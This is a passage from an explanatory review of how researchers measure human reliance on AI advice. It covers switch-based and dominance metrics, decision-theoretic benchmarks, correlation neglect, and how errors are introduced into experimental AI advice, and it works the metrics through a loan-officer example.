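Researchers must also decide how to combine participants' results. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, show that pooling everyone's answers can distort the result. Suppose one participant starts wrong on one question and rejects the AI's right answer, while another starts wrong on two and accepts the AI's right answer both times. The pooled RAIR is 67%, because the second participant supplies two of the three cases. Averaging the participants' own rates, 0% and 100%, gives 50%.

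Casolin and colleagues therefore used the average, but this also has drawbacks. A participant with one relevant case counts as much as a participant with six. A participant with no relevant cases has no rate, so the researchers assigned a rate of 50%, which pulls the average toward that value.

In their own experiment, 274 people identified birds from photographs with an AI that was right on seven of 12. Without explanations, average RAIR was 41.1% and average RSR was 88.8%. When the AI also showed similar photographs with the important parts highlighted, RAIR was 50.4% and RSR was 72.7%. Schemmer and colleagues had warned about this pattern. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any style of explanation improved reliance, and the styles that included example photographs were associated with more acceptance of wrong advice.

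### The technology-dominance measures

Campagner, Cabitza and colleagues set out the current version of the dominance measures. Dominance strength is the number of times a person changes her mind divided by the number of recommendations. For the loan officer it is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.30. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by the total number of changes. For her it is (24 − 6) ÷ 30, or 0.60. It ranges from −1, when every change introduces a mistake, to +1, when every change corrects one.

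Two further measures correspond roughly to RSR and RAIR but use odds, meaning the number of cases with an outcome divided by the number without it:

automation bias = odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice ÷ odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice

self-anchoring bias = odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice ÷ odds of giving up a wrong answer for right advice

The officer's automation bias is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (6 ÷ 94), or 1, because wrong advice misled her exactly as often as she resisted it. Her self-anchoring bias is (8 ÷ 92) ÷ (24 ÷ 76), or about 0.28, because she accepted corrections more often than she refused them.

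Casolin and colleagues argue that these ratios measure the same effects as RSR and RAIR, which they chose because they are easier to interpret. The two approaches match at the halfway point, where an automation bias of 1 always means an RSR of 50%. (Campagner and colleagues write that it means an RSR of zero, but their formula doesn't give that result.) Elsewhere, the match is only approximate. If the officer handled another 900 applications and agreed with the AI on all of them from the start, her self-anchoring bias would rise from 0.28 to 0.33, while her RAIR would stay at 75%.

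Campagner and colleagues consider it an advantage that their ratios use every case, because larger samples usually give more precise estimates. That advantage seems doubtful here, because the extra cases are ones in which the AI did not contradict the officer in the relevant way, so they don't show how she responds when it does.

The dominance measures are most useful for showing which kind of mistake a group makes. In one of the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, 12 radiologists examined 120 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Without it, the radiologists were right 79% of the time. Their automation bias was 0.02, so they almost never gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice. But their self-anchoring bias was 6.94, so they rejected far more corrections than they accepted. Their accuracy barely improved, even though an AI with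 similar accuracy and different errors could have helped them a good deal.

### Should trials that begin in agreement count?

Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out trials in which the person and the AI start with the same answer. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. If the final answer is different, she has followed neither the advice nor her first judgement, so it is questionable whether this counts as reliance. They also give an ethical reason, which is that persuading a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is quite different from repeating a mistake the doctor would have made anyway.

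Agreement can also create a false impression of skill. In an example from their 2022 paper, an AI answers ten questions right and ten wrong, and a person gets ten of the same 20 right before seeing its advice. If eight of her right answers are on questions the AI also got right, she will look very good at following right advice, even if she ignores it.

The heart study that Campagner and colleagues analysed shows how much apparent overreliance can come from shared errors. Twenty-one clinicians interpreted 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Their final answers matched the AI's in 79% of cases, and 27% of those matches were wrong. Wrong answers that matched wrong advice therefore made up about 21% of all decisions. Since the AI was wrong in 30% of cases, overreliance would be around 70% by the traditional count.

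Yet the clinicians changed their minds in only about 10% of cases. Their dominance orientation of 0.71 implies that about 8.5% of all decisions went from wrong to right and only about 1.5% from right to wrong. Nearly all of the apparent overreliance consisted of mistakes the clinicians had already made before they saw the advice.

The same figures are also the best argument against excluding these trials. In roughly one decision in five, a clinician who started with a wrong answer received AI advice that matched it. The clinicians were wrong 44% of the time on their own, so if their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, both would have started out wrong in only about 13% of cases. The same cases may be difficult for both people and AI systems, which would make false confirmation more common than the loan example suggests.

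Like the switch rate, RSR doesn't measure the harm that false confirmation may do. Without advice, the loan officer might have taken a second look at the eight mistakes that she and the AI both made, and corrected three of them. If the AI's agreement reassures her and she corrects none, she ends up with three fewer right answers, but her RSR is still 50%. A comparison group that answers twice without advice would reveal this loss.

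Campagner and colleagues try to keep the trials where the person and the AI agree by using changes in confidence. If both are right, they count the trial as appropriate reliance when the person becomes more confident. If both are wrong, they count it when the person becomes less confident, on the grounds that the advice has at least raised some doubt.

This rule lowers the scores of people who were right and sure of it from the start. In the knee study, the radiologists' final decision was correct and matched the AI's in about 65% of cases (they agreed with the AI in 71% of cases, and 91% of those decisions were correct), but the appropriate-reliance score was only 28%. So in more than a third of cases, the radiologists correctly agreed with the AI but were not counted as relying on it appropriately, apparently because their confidence had not risen.

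Reporting agreement trials separately avoids most of these difficulties. The officer's results would include an RSR of 50%, a RAIR of 75% and eight shared errors out of 100 decisions, and readers could see how much of her 70% overreliance rate came from shared errors and how much from switching to wrong advice.

### Quantity and quality

A concurrent experiment records no initial decisions, so researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR. For such data, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates the quantity of reliance from its quality. Quantity is how much advice people follow, measured by the agreement rate, and quality is how well they choose which advice to follow.

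In their example, an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. The quantity of reliance is 70% whichever seven she follows, but her accuracy varies. If she follows the seven right ones, she gets everything right. If she follows one wrong recommendation in place of a right one, she gets two answers wrong, and her accuracy falls to 80%. Two such mistakes reduce it to 60%, and three to 40%.

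The loan officer followed 86 recommendations and rejected 14. If she had rejected only wrong ones, her accuracy would have been 94%, and if she had rejected only right ones, it would have been 66%. Schoeffer and colleagues express quality as a position in this range, with 0 for the worst possible choice and 1 for the best. The officer's accuracy was 78%, so she scores (78 − 66) ÷ (94 − 66), or 0.43. If she had picked the 14 rejections at random, her accuracy would have averaged 71.6% and her quality 0.20.

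Quality scores are hard to compare when the quantities differ. If the officer had ignored the advice, her answers would have matched the AI's on 56 applications, and her accuracy would have been 60%. Her quality score would have been 0.60, higher than the 0.43 she earned by using the advice to reach 78% accuracy. Like the agreement rate, the score can't show whether the advice influenced her.

The distinction is more useful for seeing how two treatments can lead to the same accuracy in opposite ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half of its advice at random, which makes half their decisions right. One type of explanation makes people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right. Another makes them follow 90%, including every wrong recommendation, and both raise accuracy to 60%. By the traditional count, overreliance is zero with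 the first type of explanation and 100% with the second.

They also reanalysed real experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants given a static explanation followed 85.9% of the advice from an AI that was right about two thirds of the time. The advice they rejected was right more than twice as often as it was wrong (10.0% of all recommendations against 4.1%), which is about what random rejection would produce. Participants followed too much advice and also chose badly which advice to reject.

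Schoeffer and colleagues define "overreliance" differently, as following a larger share of the advice than the share that is right. The loan officer overrelies by this definition, because she followed 86% of the advice when 80% was right. The person in their ten-question example does not overrely, even though she followed all three wrong recommendations. She also rejected three of the seven right ones, so she followed seven in total, the same as the number that were right.

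### Fewer errors accepted, but no better judgement

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that research often measures reliance on good and bad AI outputs separately. Some experiments report only one of the two. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 studies reported overreliance and only eight reported under-reliance, though others may have used RAIR instead.

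*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why both are necessary. It gave 400 people two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and asked them to estimate from photographs how many beans were in two jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice generated by GPT-4o, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong half the time.

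A control group saw the advice as it was. A second group also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw coloured highlighting on words about which the model had been uncertain. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that participants had to work out the answer for themselves. Bo and colleagues excluded trials in which participants already agreed with the advice, and obtained these results for the LSAT questions:

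| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

"Unhelpful" has a slightly broader meaning here than in RSR. The questions had five options, so a participant could switch from one wrong answer to another, and Bo and colleagues counted this as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues would have left such cases out because the participant's first answer was already wrong. Participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time, so these cases can't have been rare.

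All three changes reduced how often people followed unhelpful advice, and highlighting did so nearly as well as leaving the answer unstated. But people who saw the highlighting also followed less of the helpful advice, which a researcher who looked only at unhelpful advice would have missed. They seem to have become warier of the advice in general without getting much better at telling good from bad. The drop in following helpful advice was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish its exact size.

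Bo and colleagues combined the two rates by dividing the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice that they followed. Only the reminder improved this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. This is weak support for reminders, because the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers did not correct for making 12 such comparisons. The ratio also tends to favour caution. If people followed both kinds of advice 20 percentage points less often, the ratio would rise even though the difference between the two rates stayed the same.

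In the bean-counting task, Bo and colleagues treated advice as helpful if it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate. They also had to decide how far a participant must move toward the advice to count as following it. In the control group, people followed unhelpful advice 85% of the time if any movement counted, 61% if only moving more than halfway counted, and 32% if only moving almost the whole way counted.

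None of the three changes significantly improved the ratio at any of these thresholds. Leaving out the last step of the AI's calculation, so that participants had to work out its estimate themselves, had the largest effect. When any movement counted as following the advice, this change reduced the share who followed unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but also the share who followed helpful advice from 91% to 67%.

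## When following wrong advice is a reasonable choice

Under the usual definition, anyone who accepts wrong advice has overrelied on it. But people have to decide whether to accept advice before they know whether it is wrong. Some researchers therefore compare them with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. By that standard, the loan officer with the 100 applications relied on the AI too little, even though she accepted 70% of its wrong advice.

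### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

The argument that following wrong advice is not in itself a mistake has four premises:

1. When the officer decides, she can't see the reference answer.
2. Her decision should be judged on the evidence available to her at the time.
3. When that evidence makes the AI's answer more likely to be right than her own, she should follow the AI.
4. An AI that is usually right will sometimes be wrong, and the evidence won't always show when.

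If all four are true, an officer who makes the best possible choice every time will still follow some wrong advice.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) illustrates the second premise with people who see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Those who take one may still have decided well if it stays dry. Researchers should judge the decision by whether it was the best choice given the forecast and the rewards on offer.

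*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies the same distinction to AI advice. Fok and Weld call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance, because it depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person follows the AI where she should expect it to do better than she would. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result did not choose the wrong doctor. Similarly, a person who is right 60% of the time and is unsure of an answer should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

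One persuasive example involves two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one of them defaults. If the loan officer's decisions are graded by outcome, she should have followed the AI's advice on one application and rejected it on the other. Nothing she could see distinguished the two, so she could have met this standard only by luck.

The third premise depends on what counts as available evidence, and Fok and Weld list several possibilities. A person might know only the AI's past record, or she might also know which cases give it trouble, as photographers know that automatic exposure often fails in snow. The AI's answer can also be informative. If a system rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its alarms and check only the cases it clears. Someone who knows only the past record can do no better than follow whichever is right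 more often, herself or the AI, so if she defers to the AI, she can't be more accurate than it is.

Evidence that a person could easily have checked should arguably count as available too. On this view, Skitka's students had much less excuse than the loan officer because they could have looked at their gauges, although checking them took attention away from their other tasks.

### Counting harm

One reply is that the usual count records harm, which matters whether or not anyone was at fault. An applicant wrongly refused a loan goes without the money even if the officer reasoned sensibly. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, warns that excessive deference to AI advice can cause severe harm, especially in medicine. Researchers can count how many of an AI's errors its users accept without deciding whether those users chose rationally.

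This is a good reason to keep the usual count, but not to treat it as a measure of judgement. The count also leaves out some of the harm, because a patient may suffer just as much when a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis.

People can accept right advice and reject wrong advice almost without exception, which is near-perfect reliance by the outcome-graded standard, and still make many mistakes. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. The AI's help raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%, so Blake still gets 45% of the images wrong.

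### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman turn the strategy-graded standard into a set of measurements. They point to a contradiction in earlier research. People who do better with AI advice than they would alone, but worse than the AI would alone, seem to follow the advice too little. Yet when researchers apply the usual definitions to the same experiments, they often find that most of the lost accuracy comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they follow it too much.

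The framework treats each decision as a choice between two answers, the person's initial decision and the AI's advice. The reliance level is the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

reliance level = P(final decision = AI's answer | initial decision ≠ AI's answer)

In a sequential experiment, this is the same as the switch rate. Guo and colleagues then ask what score a rational decision-maker would achieve. In the formulas below, S is the score for an answer, h is the person's initial decision, a is the AI's answer, y is the reference answer, v is everything the decision-maker can see, and E is an average over cases, or an expected value.

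rational baseline: R₀ = max(E[S(h, y)], E[S(a, y)])

The baseline is the score from always using the person's answers or always using the AI's, whichever is better on average.

rational benchmark: R = E[max(E[S(h, y) | v], E[S(a, y) | v])]

The benchmark, R, is the score from choosing the answer that the visible evidence favours in each case. R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

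Guo and colleagues define the appropriate level of reliance as how often the rational decision-maker who achieves the benchmark follows the AI. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than this and under-rely if they follow it less often. This definition doesn't depend on whether any particular advice was wrong.

A person can also follow the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases. To separate this problem from following too much or too little, Guo and colleagues calculate a third score, Rₘ. It is the best score that a rational decision-maker could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. She would rank the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer was likely to be, then follow the AI from the top of the list until she reached the person's reliance level. If B is the person's actual score, the two losses are:

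reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the share of the possible gain from choosing case by case that people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the share they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a second loan officer and her AI are each right on 70 of 100 applications. Both are right on 50, only the AI is right on 20, only the officer is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. The baseline is 70. If the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 90, and a rational decision-maker would follow the AI in 20 of the 40 disagreements.

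This officer follows the AI in 22 of them, and the AI is right in 14 of those. She scores 76. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the AI 22 times would accept two wrong answers and score 88. The officer's reliance loss is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, and her discrimination loss is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. She achieves the remaining 30% of the possible gain. She overrelies by the framework's definition, but telling her to trust the AI less would help very little.

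Guo and colleagues measure these losses in points because some departures from the appropriate reliance level don't lower the score. For example, if the person and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would give the same poor score.

### Two verdicts on the same loan officer

The first loan officer followed wrong advice in 14 of her 22 mistakes and rejected right advice in the other eight. If she had followed the AI every time, she would have scored 80 instead of 78, even though her overreliance rate, by the usual count, would have risen from 70% to 100%. But a manager who saw only the breakdown of her mistakes would probably tell her to be more sceptical of the AI.

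The officer's reliance level was 68%, the same as her switch rate. She held firm in 14 of her 44 disagreements with the AI, and the AI was right in eight of those, so it was more likely to be right than she was even when she overruled it. Unless the files contained clues she had missed, a rational decision-maker would have followed the AI in all 44. She therefore relied on the AI too little by the rational standard, even though she overrelies by the usual count.

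With a real officer, eight against six would be much too close to support a conclusion. In the example, though, the best available strategy is to always follow the AI, so the baseline and the benchmark are both 80. The two losses are therefore undefined, because their formulas would divide by zero. The officer has nothing to gain from choosing case by case until she can find better evidence about which of the AI's answers are wrong.

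### Following the AI in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues used their framework to reanalyse three experiments. One, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The reanalysis covers the part that used LSAT questions with four possible answers. Participants saw no explanation of the advice, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer, explanations of its top two answers, or sometimes one explanation and sometimes two.

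In every group, people with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve their scores further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

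The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have. But this lowered their scores only slightly, because a rational decision-maker who followed the AI equally often would have scored almost as high as the benchmark. Most of the loss came from participants accepting the AI's advice in the wrong cases. Participants beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong, rather than adjust how much they trust it overall.

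The other two reanalyses also changed the interpretation of the original results. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so participants had almost no chance of beating the AI, whatever help they received. They did better when the researchers told them the AI's accuracy than when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, so the difference came from how well participants chose which advice to follow.

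In the third experiment, from 2021, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice scored about the same as those who saw it from the start, but they came closer to what their group could have achieved. How often they followed the AI was closer to the appropriate level, although they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Answering first may therefore help people follow advice about as often as they should without helping them detect errors.

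### The difficulty of setting a benchmark

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If an experiment uses 100 unique loan files, a computer can match each file to its outcome and appear to make perfect decisions, even though nobody could have predicted those outcomes from the files. Guo and colleagues treat the score from this overfitting as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and check that those choices also work on data they set aside.

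The choice of benchmark can change both the size of the loss and the explanation for it. For the first loan officer, the overfitted benchmark would be 92, because only the eight shared errors would remain. A decision-maker with perfect knowledge who had to follow the AI 30 times, as the officer did, would score 90. The officer would then have lost two points by following the AI too rarely and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. With the benchmark of 80, she lost only two points, both by following too rarely.

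An overfitted benchmark can therefore make poor discrimination look like the main problem even when the evidence gave people little basis for telling correct advice from wrong advice. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound in their main analysis of the LSAT experiment, but they reached the same conclusion with the lower bound, which makes the result much more convincing.

Like the switch rate, the framework requires an initial decision, or some other record of what the person would have answered alone. It also doesn't fit numerical estimates well, since people can settle on a value between their own and the AI's.

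Researchers also have to know what each outcome is worth to the person deciding. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which people decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed, with these rewards:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will be on time, and such predictions are right 60% of the time. Booking then has an expected value of −10 cents (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100), while not booking has an expected value of +2 cents (−0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80). A rational person wouldn't book, even though the AI is probably right. The third premise of the argument is therefore true only when all errors are equally bad. People should choose the action with the best expected result, which is not always the one that fits the most likely answer.

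Participants can be held to this standard only if they have the information they need to meet it. In another version of the flight study, participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each bad choice costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are delayed. The researchers find that explanations make people follow wrong advice more often, and conclude that explanations promote overreliance. Hullman and colleagues object that even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have worked out the best choice from this information. Such a randomised experiment can show that explanations changed people's behaviour, but not that their decisions were bad.

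The flight study is invented, but real studies often have the same problem. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of those did so in only some conditions. Sometimes participants learned how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests but then saw cases where its accuracy was different. The mismatch can be extreme when researchers choose questions that the AI nearly always gets wrong, as in the experiments described in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*.

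### Confidence labels as a guide to errors

If people mostly lose accuracy by following advice in the wrong cases, they need a way to recognize those cases. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people do better than either they or the AI would alone only if it lets them verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze lets anyone quickly check an AI's claim that there is a way out, but when an AI highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, the reader still has to judge the review. Fok and Weld list five experiments in which explanations allowed verification, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

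*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this condition. It argues that an explanation can improve decisions without revealing the right answer, because features of the explanation may be correlated with whether the AI is right. A confidence score could help in a similar way. People can't check the answer with it, but if high scores usually accompany right answers, they can use the score to decide when to follow the advice.

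Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested how people respond to such scores. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then revise their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time. A label on each piece of advice gave the system's confidence as high, medium or low.

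On eight puzzles, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, correct advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice was labelled low confidence. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and on the other five the confidence was medium.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice, in points | 20 | 2 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

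The two biases are the technology-dominance ratios, and conservatism bias is another name for self-anchoring bias. Values above 1 mean that people chose wrongly more often than rightly. Participants mostly ignored right advice when it was labelled low-confidence. They gave up right answers more readily when wrong advice was labelled high-confidence than when it was labelled low-confidence, but even then they kept their answers more often than not.

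These results show that people act on confidence labels, but are weaker evidence that calibrated scores would help in practice. Calibration normally describes a whole set of predictions. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, so it will still make some confident mistakes. Fregosi and colleagues instead used the answer key to classify each puzzle as calibrated or miscalibrated, so every confident mistake counted as miscalibrated. Anyone who followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice would automatically do better on the calibrated puzzles.

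All the wrong advice in the miscalibrated column was labelled high-confidence, and all the wrong advice in the calibrated column was labelled low-confidence, so the two columns largely compare high confidence with low confidence. This is why the automation-bias figures for high and low confidence are also 0.46 and 0.14. The columns also contain different puzzles, which all participants saw in the same order, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty or learning may have affected the results.

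Over the whole experiment, the high and low confidence labels were right about the advice on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, so they were barely better than chance. Participants were not told this. Someone who assumed the labels meant something had a sensible reason to follow a wrong answer labeled high confidence, although this would usually be counted as overreliance.

### Counting the same evidence twice

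Agreement between a person and an AI can also be misleading. Suppose a loan officer starts with no view on whether an applicant will default, then notices past debts that make default three times as likely as repayment. She should put the chance of default at 75%. The AI predicts default too, based on the same debts. If she treats its prediction as independent evidence of equal strength, she will triple the odds again, to nine to one, and put the chance at 90%. But the prediction gave her no new evidence, so she should have stayed at 75%.

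Economists use the term correlation neglect for a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as treating agreement between sources as independent corroboration. Amine Bennouna, who studies it in AI-assisted decisions, compares the effect to an echo chamber, according to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026). An AI that repeats what people already think makes them more certain without giving them new evidence.

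Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this makes decisions worse. In their model, the person and the AI each have a collection of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She adds up the evidence like this:

combined evidence = w₁ × her evidence + w₂ × the AI's evidence

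The sign of the total determines her answer. A rational person would choose the two weights to account for the overlap. If she and the AI were equally capable, each weight would be 1 ÷ (1 + λ), so that shared clues are not counted twice. A person who neglects the overlap gives her own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's evidence a weight equal to her trust in the AI, regardless of how much of that evidence she already has.

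When a person and the AI lean the same way, counting their shared clues twice makes her too confident but doesn't change her answer. In this model, she loses accuracy only when they lean in different directions and she gives the AI too much weight. If she trusts the AI fully and already has more than half of its clues, a weak AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone. For example, if she is right 76% of the time alone and already has 90% of the AI's clues, advice from an AI that is less than about 74% accurate would make her less accurate. By the model's formulas, she would lose at most about one percentage point. Trusting the AI less would reduce the loss, so some distrust can protect people who don't notice the shared clues.

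Kong and colleagues link their model to the framework of Guo and colleagues, suggesting that misplaced trust leads to reliance loss and that ignoring the overlap leads to discrimination loss. They then apply the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

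Advice raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, even though they gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight a rational person would have given it. The overlap was small, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At that weight, double counting could make people do worse than they did alone only if the overlap was above about 86%. The experiment therefore gives no sign that correlation neglect did much harm. The data also rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely.

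The larger problem seemed to be that workers rejected good advice. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

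With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. Reading the response apparently helped the workers recognise some of the weaker model's mistakes.

The rule also had an advantage over the workers because it used the AI's accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at the same question, whereas each worker saw only one response. A worker who rejected GPT-4o's answer to a question it nearly always gets right may have had no way of knowing that.

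## How errors get into the advice

Wrong advice can enter an experiment in three ways. Natural errors are mistakes a real AI system makes on ordinary cases. Selected errors come from questions that researchers picked because the system fails on them. Seeded errors are wrong answers that researchers write themselves or instruct a system to give. The same people may follow one kind of error far more often than another, so the rate at which they follow wrong advice is hard to interpret without knowing where the errors came from.

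Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used an actual AI system and seven simulated one. Researchers can run a real system and still choose its mistakes, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews, so those 15 studies did not necessarily involve natural errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists how the errors arose in 18 studies of people using AI advice, and describes the errors as naturalistic in only one.

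### What each kind of error controls

Natural errors preserve the link between the AI's mistakes and the cases people bring to it, so if the AI tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, the experiment reproduces that pattern. But an accurate AI produces few errors. If it is right 95% of the time, a participant who answers 20 questions will see one wrong answer on average, and many participants will see none. Wrong advice also tends to come on different kinds of questions from right advice, so people may do worse with it partly because those questions are harder.

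Selecting questions that the system answered wrongly gives researchers plenty of real errors in the system's original wording, and lets them show every participant the same ones. But the researchers then choose the share of wrong advice, which may be far from what participants have learned to expect from AI. The questions may also be unusual, such as ones about obscure facts that participants have no means of checking. They go out of date too, because a newer model may answer them correctly.

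Seeded errors give researchers the most control. Researchers can show one participant a right answer and another a wrong answer to the same question, as Shaw and Nave did with hidden prompts, so a difference in accuracy can't come from the difficulty of the question. They can also introduce errors only after participants have seen the system do well. But seeded errors don't show that a real system would make the same errors, or make them in the same way. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told language models to argue for assigned answers in conversation, and some of the wrong answers were hard for the models to defend coherently. Poorly defended errors may make people seem better at resisting errors than they are.

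### Natural errors in medical conversations

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the study with naturalistic errors. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Then 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two scenarios.

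Bean and colleagues required three groups to consult a language model and let a control group use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
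| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants given a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

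Some of the models' errors began with the participants. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. An experiment that shows participants a fixed wrong answer captures none of this, because the participants play no part in producing the error.

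Participants got poor results both by following wrong advice and by leaving out correct suggestions. The models named a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one, so in at least 31 of every 100 conversations the participant left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as right if any listed condition was relevant, so a participant who copied everything the model suggested would have scored about 69%. People were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. About 34% of the conditions that the models named were relevant, compared with 39% of those that participants listed.

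This design shows how well people fared with these models when nobody had arranged for the models to make mistakes. It can't give a rate of following wrong advice comparable to Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, because every conversation was different, a single reply could contain both right and wrong suggestions, and participants gave no answer of their own before consulting the model.

### Tempting, absurd and expert-only errors

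How plausible an error is can matter as much as whether the advice contains one. Suppose an AI wrongly tells a loan officer that an applicant will default. The error is tempting if the AI cites a missed payment that already worried her, and absurd if it cites the applicant's birth on a Tuesday. If the AI has misread a pension liability in the accounts of the applicant's business, perhaps only an accountant would notice.

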